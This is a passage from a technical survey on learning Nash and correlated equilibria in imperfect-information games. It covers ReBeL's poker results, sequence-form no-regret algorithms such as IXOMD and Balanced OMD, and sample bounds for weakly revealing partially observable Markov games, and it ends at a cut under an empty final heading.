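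ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, by 0.165 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 0.069. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.) It averaged less than two seconds per hand. The training data was generated on 90 machines, each with eight graphics processors. In a shortened form of poker, its policy was about as close to equilibrium as 125 rounds of CFR on the whole game would get, while a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful. In four small versions of the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the players' average gain from deviating was between 0.015 and 0.024.

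The version that beat Kim used a faster variant of CFR that the theorem does not cover. This variant updates beliefs from average policies and reuses old values, and Brown and colleagues had no proof that it is sound. A version with the proven form of CFR lost narrowly to BabyTartanian8, an earlier champion program that the faster version beat.

### After ReBeL

ReBeL's network needs an input for every infoset in the public state. In Texas hold'em, that is 2,652 probabilities, one for each possible hand of each player. Brown and colleagues considered this impractical for Recon Chess, where players have very little common knowledge. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) addresses such games and reports superhuman play in Fog of War chess, where players can't see most of their opponent's pieces.

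Other programs work with a sample of the possible situations. *MAPLE* (2026) adapts the search method of AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, to games with hidden information. According to the paper, searching a full infoset is intractable in most such games, and situations drawn uniformly at random are often far from the real one. Researchers are also still working on the problem of ties. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) studies the benefit of choosing more carefully among the equilibria of the remaining game.

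Beliefs may not be needed for strong play. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a neural network for a real-time strategy game by plain policy-gradient self-play, using only wins and losses as rewards. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These scores do not bound how much an opponent could gain by exploiting the program's weaknesses.

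### Known and unknown rules

Most of this work solves games whose rules are known. ReBeL generates its own training data, but it needs the rules to look a few moves ahead and to update its beliefs. Garrido-Merchán warns that a reduction that works for planning may not work for learning, because updating beliefs requires the transition and observation probabilities. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) considers search when the program must also learn the model.

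A learner who can estimate the rules by counting hidden states, as described earlier, can solve the estimated game with a belief-based method. Otherwise, she has to learn a model of states she never sees, which is harder. In the setting of Kozuno and colleagues, she can't compute the belief she would need to use as the state.

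## How are equilibria learned from information sets instead, and what does it cost?

A player who can neither see the state nor compute beliefs can still learn from the episodes she plays if the game is a tree and she has perfect recall. Algorithms for this setting represent her whole strategy in a form that makes her expected payoff linear, rather than giving each infoset a fixed value. They then use no-regret learning, which works even if the payoffs keep changing.

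### One factor for each player

In a tree, every situation has a single history, so its probability is one product. In the coin game with the stake card turned face down, suppose the max-player shows heads with probability 0.6 everywhere and the min-player tosses fairly. Both show heads at the first step, the stake becomes high, and the max-player then shows heads and the min-player tails. This happens with probability

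$$\tfrac34\times(0.6\times0.6)\times(0.5\times0.5)=0.0675.$$

The three factors belong to chance, the max-player and the min-player. Kozuno and colleagues split the probability of any situation $s$ and joint action $(a,b)$ at step $h$ in the same way:

$$\Pr(s,a,b)=\underbrace{p_{1:h}(s)}_{\text{chance}}\times\underbrace{\mu_{1:h}(x,a)}_{\text{max-player}}\times\underbrace{\nu_{1:h}(y,b)}_{\text{min-player}},$$

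where $x$ and $y$ are the players' infosets in situation $s$. The factor $\mu_{1:h}(x,a)$ multiplies the max-player's own action probabilities from the start up to $a$. The list of these products for all infosets and actions is her strategy in *sequence form*.

The formula depends on both assumptions. If several histories led to the same state, its probability would be a sum of such products, which generally doesn't split into one factor per player. Without perfect recall, she could have reached two situations in the same infoset by taking different actions, so one number per infoset and action would not be enough.

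A list of numbers is a valid sequence form if none is negative and the numbers for the actions at each infoset $x_h$ add up to the number for the action $a_{h-1}$ that led there:

$$\sum_{a}\mu_{1:h}(x_h,a)=\mu_{1:h-1}(x_{h-1},a_{h-1}).$$

At the start, the sum is 1. In the face-down game, the max-player has $2^{73}$ deterministic plans, but her sequence form has only $XA=146$ numbers.

The expected payoff is the sum of the rewards for each situation and joint action, each multiplied by its probability. It is therefore bilinear, meaning linear in each player's sequence form when the other's is fixed, as in a matrix game.

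### Averages that keep their payoff

In the earlier two-step game, the max-player earns 1 against an opponent who always shows heads if she uses either of two Markov policies. Under the first, she shows heads in the first step, then heads in $U$ and tails in $W$. Under the second, she makes the opposite choice each time. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities in each state reduces her payoff to 1/2.

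Suppose we now unroll the game into a tree, so that she has a separate infoset for each pair of first coins, and average the sequence forms. Her first coin is heads half the time. After showing heads she continues as in the first policy, because the second policy never shows heads first, and after showing tails she continues as in the second. Her payoff stays at 1. In state $U$ she now repeats her first coin, which a Markov policy can't do.

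For policies $\mu^1,\dots,\mu^T$, Kozuno and colleagues give the average as

$$\bar\mu_h(a\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^T\mu^t_{1:h}(x,a)}{\sum_{t=1}^T\mu^t_{1:h-1}(x)},$$

where the denominator adds up the probabilities with which her own choices led to $x$. A policy that rarely goes to an infoset therefore has little influence on what the average does there.

### A linear problem for each player

If the opponent uses policy $\nu^t$ in episode $t$, the loss of action $a$ at the max-player's infoset $x$ is

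$$\ell_h^t(x,a)=\sum_{s\in x}\sum_b p_{1:h}(s)\,\nu^t_{1:h}(y(s),b)\,\big(1-r_h(s,a,b)\big).$$

This already includes the probability that chance and the opponent lead to $x$, but not her own probability of going there. Her expected loss in the episode is the sum of $\mu_{1:h}(x,a)\,\ell_h^t(x,a)$ over all infosets and actions. We can write this as $\langle\mu,\ell^t\rangle$, so her regret against the best fixed policy is

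$$\max_{\mu^\dagger}\sum_{t=1}^T\langle\mu^t-\mu^\dagger,\ell^t\rangle .$$

The player no longer needs to know which mix of hidden situations to expect. When the opponent changes policy, the player's losses change too, and a no-regret learner can handle any sequence of losses. Kozuno and colleagues point out that their bound holds even if an adversary picks a new game for every episode, provided the player's tree stays the same.

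If both players learn this way, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, as in a matrix game. Competing efficiently with the best fixed policy is intractable in general Markov games because of the parity-with-noise problem. The tree makes it possible, although "efficiently" now means polynomial in the number of infosets.

### Learning along one path

A player who sees only her own infosets, actions and rewards doesn't observe these losses and has to estimate them. The algorithm IXOMD ("implicit exploration online mirror descent") of Kozuno and colleagues estimates the loss at each infoset and action she has just visited by

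$$\tilde\ell_h^t(x,a)=\frac{1-r_h^t}{\mu^t_{1:h}(x,a)+\gamma},$$

and every other loss by zero. As in V-learning, she divides by a probability plus a small number $\gamma$, but the probability now covers all her choices up to that action.

Dividing by her own probability removes the distortion in V-learning's records. In the earlier Coin Toss example, the min-player got to guess 25 times with heads, while she was taking part in 10% of the episodes, and 250 times with tails, while she was taking part in all of them. Dividing 25 by 0.1 and 250 by 1 gives 250 each, so heads and tails count equally, as they do under the max-player's average policy.

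Without $\gamma$, a loss of 1 on a path she takes with probability 0.001 would count as 1,000. Setting $\gamma=0.01$ reduces this to about 91. The estimates are then slightly too low on average, but they vary much less.

She then chooses the policy that minimises

$$\eta\,\langle\mu,\tilde\ell^t\rangle+\sum_{h,x,a}\mu_{1:h}(x,a)\log\frac{\mu_h(a\mid x)}{\mu_h^t(a\mid x)} .$$

The first term favours actions with low estimated losses, and $\eta$ sets how strongly. The second term, a *dilated* entropy distance, penalises changes to the current policy. It measures the change at each infoset separately and weights it by the new policy's probability of reaching that infoset.

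Because of this structure, the minimum has a simple formula, and the policy changes only at the infosets she visited. Let $\mu_h$ be the probability of the action she took at step $h$ and $\tilde\ell_h$ its estimated loss. Starting from $Z_{H+1}=1$, the algorithm works backwards through the episode:

$$Z_h=1-\mu_h+\mu_h\,e^{-\eta\tilde\ell_h}Z_{h+1}.$$

It multiplies the probability of the action taken by $e^{-\eta\tilde\ell_h}Z_{h+1}/Z_h$ and divides the probabilities of the other actions by $Z_h$.

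Suppose she has two actions at each of two steps and chooses evenly between them. Her loss is 0 at the first step and 1 at the second. With $\gamma=0.05$ and $\eta=0.1$, the estimated loss of her second action is $1/(0.25+0.05)$, or about 3.3. Its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.42. The probability of her first action falls only to 0.46, because she could still have chosen the other action at the second step.

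An update takes time proportional to $HA$, however large the tree is. The player doesn't need a list of her infosets, only the actions available at the ones she reaches and rough bounds on $A$, $B$ and $H$. If both players use IXOMD for $T$ episodes, their combined gain from deviating is of order $(X\sqrt A+Y\sqrt B)/\sqrt T$, without factors of $H$ and logarithms. An $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium therefore takes about

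$$\frac{X^2A+Y^2B}{\varepsilon^2}\text{ episodes.}$$

### Exploring in proportion to the tree

The square of $X$ comes partly from using the same $\gamma$ everywhere. In the proof, the underestimates add at most $\gamma$ to the regret bound for each infoset and action in each episode, or $\gamma TXA$ in total. Random errors in the estimates add up to about $X/\gamma$. The best choice is $\gamma=1/\sqrt{TA}$, which makes both terms $X\sqrt{AT}$.

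Bai and colleagues replace $\gamma$ with a number that depends on the infoset. They first define a *balanced exploration policy* for each step $h$. At earlier steps, this policy chooses each action in proportion to the number of infosets at step $h$ that can follow it. From step $h$ on, it chooses uniformly. In the earlier tree, where one first action leads to a single infoset and the other to 1,000, the balanced policy for the second step takes the first action with probability 1/1001 and the other with probability 1000/1001. If chance then picks among the 1,000 evenly, the policy visits all 1,001 infosets equally often.

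Let $\mu^\star_{1:h}(x,a)$ be the sequence form of this policy. What makes it useful is that for every policy $\mu$,

$$\sum_{x,a}\frac{\mu_{1:h}(x,a)}{\mu^\star_{1:h}(x,a)}=X_hA,$$

where $X_h$ is the number of infosets at step $h$. In the example, leaving aside the actions at the second step, a player who always goes to the single infoset gets a sum of 1,001. A player who always goes to the other side gets 1,000 terms of $1001/1000$, which also add up to 1,001.

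The algorithm Balanced OMD uses $\gamma\mu^\star_{1:h}(x,a)$ in place of $\gamma$. The underestimates now cost at most $\gamma$ times the loss of the balanced policies, or $\gamma TH$ in total. The random errors cost about $XA/\gamma$, by the identity above. With $\gamma=\sqrt{XA/(HT)}$, both costs are $\sqrt{HXAT}$, so $X$ appears only under the root. The algorithm also divides the terms of the dilated distance by $\mu^\star_{1:h}(x,a)$, since the cost of changing the policy would otherwise still grow like $X$. Its total regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3XAT}$, and two players find an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in about

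$$\frac{H^3(XA+YB)}{\varepsilon^2}\text{ episodes.}$$

No algorithm can do much better. Bai and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the upper bound up to logarithms and factors of $H$. Their proof uses trees in which a player makes $H$ choices and receives a reward only at the end, so she has to try each of the $A^H$ combinations to learn its reward.

### A local learner at every infoset

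Balanced CFR, also from Bai and colleagues, builds on counterfactual regret minimisation, the method ReBeL used in its search. Like V-learning, it runs a separate learner at each of a player's decision points, but it bases each learner's losses on counterfactual values. If every local regret is small, the regret of the whole strategy is also small.

To estimate the losses at step $h$, the player follows the balanced policy through step $h$ and her current policy afterwards, while her opponent follows his current policy throughout. She divides the observed loss by the balanced policy's probability of the path. She needs no $\gamma$, because the balanced policy gives no path a needlessly small probability. But each round takes $H$ episodes for each player, so the total number of episodes rises to $H^4(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$.

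The guarantee also applies to policies that the player doesn't follow during training. Pasteris, Savani and Turocy (2026) point out in *Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game* that methods of this family find equilibria but don't bound a player's true regret. The missing bound matters if the player can lose money while she learns, but not if the training games are only practice.

### When nobody has mapped the tree

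Both balanced algorithms must be given which infosets can follow which actions, though not the probabilities or rewards. Bai and colleagues consider this a mild requirement because one pass through the tree provides that information. The requirement is more serious if the learner can only play episodes from the start.

*Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* shows that a player can learn without knowing the game tree in advance, but needs more episodes by a factor of $H$. Its Balanced FTRL algorithm requires the tree in advance and needs $H(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Adaptive FTRL instead adjusts its regularisation to the transitions it observes, and needs $H^2(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

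The paper also proves that the remaining factor of $H$ is unavoidable if the number of actions may vary between infosets. Suppose a player chooses among $K$ actions at the start and then receives the same reward $H$ times, with only one action available at each later infoset. The total reward is up to $H$, so comparing the $K$ actions takes about $H^2K/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The tree has about $HK$ actions in total, so the number of episodes is about $H$ times the total number of actions, divided by $\varepsilon^2$.

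The table compares the algorithms, omitting constants and logarithms. The last column applies the formulas to the face-down coin game, with $X=73$, $Y=21$, $A=B=2$, $H=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The factor of $H$ for IXOMD comes from the theorem of Kozuno and colleagues; *Adapting to game trees* lists $H^2$ instead.

| Algorithm | Episodes | Must know the tree | Face-down coin game |
|---|---|---|---|
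| IXOMD | $H(X^2A+Y^2B)/\varepsilon^2$ | No | 3,500,000 |
| Balanced CFR | $H^4(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes | 1,500,000 |
| Balanced OMD | $H^3(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes | 510,000 |
| Adaptive FTRL | $H^2(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | No | 170,000 |
| Balanced FTRL | $H(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes | 56,000 |
| *Lower bound, same number of actions everywhere* | $(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | | 19,000 |

The ranking may be a poor predictor of actual performance, because IXOMD, Balanced OMD and the two FTRL algorithms performed about equally well in the experiments in *Adapting to game trees*.

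### Learning the rules of the tree

All these algorithms are model-free. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, instead build a model of the game while exploring it. Their learner plays from the start of the game, but it observes more than a player's own information sets. At every node it visits, it observes the possible next nodes and upper and lower bounds on the payoffs that can follow.

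After each episode, the algorithm builds two versions of the part of the tree it has explored. The first gives the max-player the highest payoffs consistent with the data, and the second gives her the lowest. Both include an allowance for sampling error at each chance node, which shrinks as the node is visited more often. Unexplored branches get the highest possible payoff in the first version and the lowest in the second. The algorithm solves both versions by linear programming. Each player explores with her strategy from the version that favours her. At the end, the algorithm returns each player's strategy from the other version, and the difference between the two versions' values bounds the players' combined gain from deviating.

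This separation avoids the earlier failure, in which two optimistic players never showed tails at the same time. In that example, the pessimistic min-player shows tails at most half the time, which is safe in the true game.

Later papers restate the bound in different ways. Bai and colleagues list it as $S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while Kozuno and colleagues list a gap that corresponds to $(X^2A+Y^2B)/\varepsilon^2$. The original contains neither formula. After $T$ episodes, the expected value of the smallest gap found so far is at most

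$$2C\sqrt{\frac{2M}{T}}+\frac NT,$$

where $C$ is the number of chance nodes and $N$ the number of all nodes in the explored part, and $M$ grows with the number of outcomes at a chance node and with $\log T$. This amounts to an order of $C^2M/\varepsilon^2+N/\varepsilon$ episodes. Infosets don't appear at all, so a game with few infosets but many hidden situations could be expensive.

However, the bound depends only on the explored part of the game, and the learner can calculate her current gap without knowing the rest. Zhang and Sandholm tested the method on a bidding game with 54,421 nodes and a small poker game with 166,366. In both, it produced useful guarantees from fewer episodes than the game has nodes.

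### Correlated equilibria in trees

When there are more than two players, or their interests are not opposed, no-regret learning leads to correlated play. If all players use Balanced OMD and a mediator then picks a training episode at random and has them play their policies from it, the result is an approximate *normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium*, the version of coarse correlated equilibrium for game trees. Bai and colleagues show that this takes about $H^3\max_iX_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $X_i$ and $A_i$ are player $i$'s numbers of infosets and actions. As in V-learning, the bound depends on the largest count among the players instead of the product of their counts.

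Independent learners thus produce an equilibrium by playing, which Foster and colleagues showed is intractable in Markov games. Their result covers only lists of policies that are short relative to the size of the game. Here, the number of episodes grows with the number of infosets, so the list would be exponentially long in a long game.

In an *extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, the mediator recommends an action at each infoset a player reaches. She may deviate after hearing it, but the mediator then gives her no further recommendations. Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, gave the first algorithm that learns such an equilibrium from bandit feedback with a bound on the number of episodes. They also defined a family of equilibria in which the mediator stops giving a player recommendations only after she has deviated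 $K$ times. Setting $K=0$ gives the normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium, $K=1$ gives the extensive-form correlated equilibrium, and each increase in $K$ makes the requirement strictly stronger.

Ordinary regret at an infoset is not enough for these equilibria. The recommendations a player has heard may tell her something about the others' plans, and if she deviated earlier, they differ from the actions she took. The learner at each infoset must therefore do well for every possible list of earlier recommendations at once. It does this by weighting each episode by the probability that her policy at the time would have recommended that list. The number of lists grows roughly like $A_i^K$, and the algorithm needs about

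$$\frac{\max_iX_iA_i^{K+1}}{\varepsilon^2}\text{ episodes,}$$

without factors of $H$. For $K=1$ and ten actions, this is ten times the number for the coarse kind. V-learning paid the same extra factor of $A$ for correlated equilibria in Markov games.

The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the definition of a deviation. Under the earlier definition, a player can plan to deviate after one particular recommendation at one infoset. Song and colleagues let her plan deviations in several branches at once, so her possible gain can be up to $X_iA_i$ times larger. The two definitions agree on exact equilibria, but an approximate equilibrium under the earlier definition may have a much larger $\varepsilon$ under theirs.

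### Current policies and changing opponents

The algorithms so far return average policies, but the players' current policies may remain far from equilibrium. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* that the current policies can also converge, in both matrix games and game trees. With high probability, the players' combined gain from deviating after $t$ episodes is of order $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. For matrix games, this matches the earlier lower bound for players who see only their own actions and payoffs.

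The algorithm adds a penalty of $-\log\mu_{1:h}(x,a)$ for each infoset and action, which becomes very large as that probability approaches zero. The penalty's strength falls over time like $t^{-1/4}$. Dividing a loss by a small probability $p$ can produce an estimate of $1/p$, but the penalty makes the updates weight squared errors by $p^2$, so the noise stays bounded.

The bound contains the factor $(XA+YB)/t^{1/4}$, which shrinks slowly as the number of episodes $t$ grows. In the face-down coin game, $XA+YB$ is 188, so this factor alone takes about $10^{13}$ episodes to fall to 0.1. Every update also changes the whole tree, whereas IXOMD changes only one path. Fiegel and colleagues leave open whether there is an update that needs less computation.

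Low regret against one fixed strategy may also be a poor goal if the opponent changes her behaviour. Suppose the max-player in Coin Toss plays on only with heads for the first half of the episodes and only with tails for the second. Any fixed guess is right half the time, but a min-player who switched once would always be right. Pasteris and colleagues therefore compare the learner with any sequence of $K$ successive strategies. If $N_A$ is the total number of actions at all her infosets, their algorithm has an expected regret of about

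$$\Big(\frac1\rho+\rho K\Big)\sqrt{HN_AT},$$

where $\rho$ is a parameter. A player who knows $K$ can set $\rho=1/\sqrt K$, so that the regret grows like $\sqrt K$. Competing with nine successive strategies then costs three times as much as competing with one.

The algorithm largely follows Balanced OMD, but after each episode it mixes a little uniform play into the policy at every infoset the player visited, so an action that has done badly for a long time keeps enough probability to recover. The player must know the tree, and the opponent must have fixed her play in advance, so the bound doesn't directly cover self-play, where each player reacts to the other.

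### What it costs to turn a visible game into a tree

Counting infosets makes sense when players have to remember their observations to play well. If the state is visible, it can be extremely wasteful. Consider a Markov game with $S=10$ states, $A=B=2$ actions and $H=40$ steps. Since $AB$ and $A+B$ are both 4, the main term of Nash-VI's bound and the lower bound for Markov games have the same value:

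$$\frac{H^3S(A+B)}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{2.56\text{ million}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

To apply Balanced OMD, one has to unroll the game into a tree in which the players have perfect recall. Even if each player remembered only her own actions, she would have at least $2^{39}$ infosets at the last step, or about $5.5\times10^{11}$. The sum $XA+YB$ is then more than $2\times10^{12}$, even before the factor $H^3$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a million episodes per second, the Markov-game expression gives about four minutes and the tree expression gives seven years. The full tree is far larger, because the players also remember the states and each other's actions. If any state can follow any other, each player has about $3\times10^{62}$ infosets at the last step.

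The unrolled game isn't necessarily this hard to learn, because the lower bound for trees relies on games in which every path may have a different reward. In an unrolled Markov game, all infosets with the same state and step have the same future, but the tree algorithms learn each one separately. Their guarantees still apply to the unrolled game, but they aren't polynomial in $S$, $A$, $B$ and $H$.

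Merging the infosets that share a state would restore the small size, but the player would forget how she reached that state. Her payoff would no longer be bilinear, and averaging could fail again, as it did with the Markov policies in the two-step game.

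## Can games with hidden states be learned without a tree?

Tree methods can also be wasteful when many histories lead to the same hidden state. Ideally, bounds would grow with the number of hidden states, as the bounds for Markov games grow with the number of visible ones. No algorithm can achieve such bounds for every partially observable Markov game, even when there is only one player.

### A lock that gives no feedback

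Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, prove this with a game that works like a combination lock. At each of $H$ steps, a player chooses one of $A$ actions, only one of which is correct. The hidden state is "good" until her first mistake and "bad" from then on. She sees only the step number. After the last step, she receives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ if every choice was correct, and with probability $1/2$ otherwise.

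Nothing she sees before the end depends on what she does, so she has to test each of the $A^H$ combinations separately. This takes on the order of $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, although the game has only two states per step. With two actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ is about 100 million. If she could see the state, she would notice each wrong action at once and reach the last step in the good state after at most 19 mistakes, and only her final choice would need repeated trials.

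The bounds for trees are consistent with this result. A player with perfect recall has a separate infoset for every sequence of her past actions, so she has about a million infosets in this example.

Computation is a second obstacle, even when the rules are known. For one player, finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory. Liu and Zhang (2023) note in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* that for a team whose members see different things, the task can be NEXP-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for the general problem.

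### Observations that reveal enough

The lock is hard because both states produce the same observations. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) excludes such cases with a condition called *weakly revealing*. Liu and colleagues extend this condition to several players in their work on partially observable Markov games.

Let $\mathbb O_h$ be a matrix with one column for each state, listing the probabilities of all possible observations in that state at step $h$. The game is $\alpha$-weakly revealing if the smallest singular value of each of these matrices is at least $\alpha>0$. For any two probability distributions $\nu$ and $\nu'$ over the states, this implies

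$$\|\mathbb O_h(\nu-\nu')\|_2\ge\alpha\,\|\nu-\nu'\|_2 .$$

Different mixtures of states must therefore produce noticeably different observations, though a single observation need not identify the state. With two states, a sensor that identifies the correct one with probability 0.85 gives $\alpha=0.7$, and a sensor that is correct only 51% of the time gives $\alpha=0.02$. In the lock, $\alpha=0$.

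Observations must distinguish different mixtures of states, not just individual states. Suppose one state always shows red, another always shows blue, and a third shows each colour half the time. The third looks like an even mixture of the first two, so $\alpha=0$. If the state stays the same for two steps, however, the third state sometimes shows red and then blue, which the mixture never does. Liu and colleagues also cover games where the observations from $m$ consecutive steps distinguish the mixtures. The number of episodes then grows exponentially with $m$.

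With several players, the condition applies to their *joint* observations. In Coin Toss, the min-player sees nothing that depends on the coin, so her observations alone would give $\alpha=0$. But the max-player sees the coin, so their joint observations identify the state. This is enough in self-play, because one program controls both players and can learn the rules from both players' records. Each policy it returns still uses only what its own player sees. Requiring every player's own observations to be revealing would exclude most card games.

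### Keeping every plausible model

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues is called OMLE-Equilibrium, where OMLE stands for "optimistic maximum likelihood estimation". A *model* here is a complete guess about the starting state, the transition rule and the observation probabilities. The algorithm starts with all models that are $\alpha$-weakly revealing and repeats these steps:

1. For each player and each combination of deterministic plans, it finds the highest value that any remaining model gives her.
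2. It treats these values as the payoffs of one large matrix game, in which each action is a complete plan, and computes a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium.
3. It plays one episode with the resulting joint policy and records all players' observations and actions.
4. It keeps only the models whose log-likelihood on all the data so far is within $\beta$ of the best.

At the end, it returns one of the joint policies it has played, chosen at random.

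The margin $\beta$ is necessary because the true model is rarely the one that fits best. Suppose a coin shows heads 55 times in 100 tosses. The best-fitting probability of heads is 0.55, but the log-likelihood of a fair coin is only about 0.5 below that of the best fit. For a coin with an 80% chance of heads, it is about 16 below. A margin of 3 would keep the fair coin and discard the 80% coin. The algorithm's margin grows roughly with the number of unknown probabilities in the model.

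As long as the true model remains in the set, the optimistic values $\overline V_i$ are at least as high as the true ones. Since $\pi$ is an equilibrium of the optimistic matrix game, no player can do better than $\overline V_i^{\pi}$ by deviating in that game, and therefore

$$V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi}\le\overline V_i^{\pi}-V_i^{\pi}.$$

A player's gain from deviating is thus at most the amount by which the algorithm overestimates the value of the policy it is about to play. If that amount is large, some model not yet ruled out makes wrong predictions about this policy, and playing the policy produces evidence against that model.

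The weakly revealing condition limits how often such surprises can occur. In the lock, a model can fit every past episode and still be wrong about a combination nobody has tried, so there can be $A^H$ surprises. In a weakly revealing game, past observations also constrain the hidden transitions, which are the same under new policies as under old ones.

### What the guarantee costs

The regret bound of Liu and colleagues implies that an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium of any of the three kinds takes about

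$$\frac{S^4A^2O^2\,(S^2A+SO)}{\alpha^4\varepsilon^2}\text{ episodes,}$$

up to logarithms and a polynomial in $H$. Here $A$ is the number of joint actions and $O$ the number of joint observations. Both are products over the players, so the bound is polynomial only if the number of players is fixed. If each player has two actions and two observations, the factor $A^2O^2$ is 256 for two players and about $10^{12}$ for ten.

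Some dependence on $\alpha$ is unavoidable, because it takes about $1/\alpha^2$ readings to distinguish a sensor that is right with probability $(1+\alpha)/2$ from a coin toss. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares lower bounds for one player with the best algorithms known at the time. The table leaves out logarithms and factors of $H$, and applies when there are at least about $SA$ observations. Chen and colleagues measure $\alpha$ slightly differently.

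| Observations needed to reveal the state | Best algorithm | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| One step | $S^2OA/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $S\sqrt O\,A/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| $m\ge2$ steps | $S^2OA^m/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $(S^{3/2}+SA)\sqrt O\,A^{m-1}/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

In the second row, the number of episodes needed grows at least as fast as $S^{3/2}$, whereas a single player who sees the state needs a number proportional to $S$. The regret also grows faster. Chen and colleagues show that any algorithm with a polynomial bound has regret of at least order $T^{2/3}$ after $T$ episodes, compared with $\sqrt T$ when one step is enough.

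The running time of OMLE-Equilibrium is a more serious problem than its use of data. A player with two observations and two actions can see 699,050 histories over ten steps, so she has $2^{699{,}050}$ deterministic plans, a number with about 210,000 digits. The matrix game has a row or column for each plan. Liu and colleagues note that all earlier algorithms with guarantees for large classes of hidden-state problems also need more than polynomial time, even with one player.

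Liu and Zhang reduce the running time by adding two assumptions. They require *observability*, a condition similar to weak revealing, and they let the players share part of what they have seen, for example after a delay. The shared information plays the same role as it did for the coordinator of Nayyar and colleagues. Under these assumptions, the players can compress the shared information into a short memory of recent events. The number of samples and the running time are then both *quasi-polynomial*: they grow roughly like $n^{\log n}$, faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. The method finds Nash equilibria in zero-sum and cooperative games, and correlated equilibria in others. Liu and Zhang also prove hardness results to justify both assumptions.

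### Every tree is a revealing game

Both kinds of game that this account began with are weakly revealing. A Markov game with a visible state is weakly revealing because the observations identify the state. Liu and colleagues prove that every timeable extensive-form game with perfect recall is also weakly revealing, with $\alpha=1$.

The proof replaces the hidden state with the list of all players' current infosets. With perfect recall, this list contains everything the players have seen and done, so the next list depends only on the current list and the joint action. Each player sees her own infoset, so the joint observation is the whole list and the matrix $\mathbb O_h$ is the identity, whose singular values are all 1. Rewards may depend on things no player has seen, so the new game gives all rewards at the end, drawing the total from its distribution given the final infosets and actions.

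Polynomial bounds for weakly revealing games therefore also apply to trees, but they are much worse than the bounds of methods designed for trees, because the new number of states is the *product* of the players' infoset counts. At the last step of the coin game with the stake card face down, the players have 64 and 16 infosets, so there are $64\times16=1{,}024$ possible pairs. Using this number for both $S$ and $O$ gives a bound for OMLE-Equilibrium of about $10^{28}$ episodes for $\varepsilon=0.1$, even without factors of $H$. The expression for Balanced OMD was 510,000. Liu and colleagues suggest that an algorithm might avoid the product by exploiting the special structure of these games.

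The converse fails because unrolling a game into a tree can make it exponentially larger. The earlier two-state example is weakly revealing, but its tree needs on the order of $4^{H-1}$ infosets.

So a single theorem covers Markov games, trees and many games that are neither. The algorithm fits models of the whole game and compares complete plans, and its sample bound depends on the number of underlying states. The theorem doesn't restore values at information sets or the ability to compute equilibria one state at a time.

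### An opponent whose observations stay secret

In self-play, the program sees every player's observations, but a player facing a real opponent sees only her own. Liu and colleagues prove that she may then need exponentially many episodes to match the value of the game.

The example can be pictured as a house with two wings. The max-player starts in the upper or lower wing at random and then chooses between two rooms 20 times. In each pair, one room has an alarm that shows the min-player where the max-player is. The max-player always knows which room she is in but never learns whether it has an alarm. At the end, the min-player names a wing, and the max-player wins 1 if the answer is wrong.

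Suppose the min-player names the correct wing if she has seen an alarm and otherwise says "upper". The max-player then wins only if she starts in the lower wing and avoids every alarm. Only one of about a million paths lets her win, and she learns nothing from the others except that she lost. On average, she needs about a million episodes to find it, even if she knows her opponent's policy and all the rules except the positions of the alarms. If she knew those positions too, she would win half the time. The game is weakly revealing with $\alpha=1$, since the two players' observations together identify the state.

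In Markov games with visible states, by contrast, a player using V-learning can approach the value of the game without seeing her opponent's actions.

The difficulty disappears if the players can watch a *replay* after each episode that shows everyone's observations and actions, as many video games allow. If the max-player knows that each pair of rooms contains exactly one alarm, she can locate all of them from one replay from each wing. For weakly revealing games in general, Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OMLE-Adversary, keeps the plausible models as before. In each episode, it finds the model and policy with the highest guaranteed payoff against any opponent, and plays that policy. Its regret against the value of the game after $K$ episodes is at most $\sqrt K$ times a polynomial in $S$, $A$, $O$, $H$ and $1/\alpha$.

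Replays are not enough if revealing the state takes several steps. Liu and colleagues construct another combination lock in which the state becomes visible one step later if the min-player takes a certain action. This game satisfies the two-step condition, but if the min-player never takes that action, the max-player must try exponentially many combinations, even if she sees everything the min-player sees.

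### Opponents who respond to a player's policy

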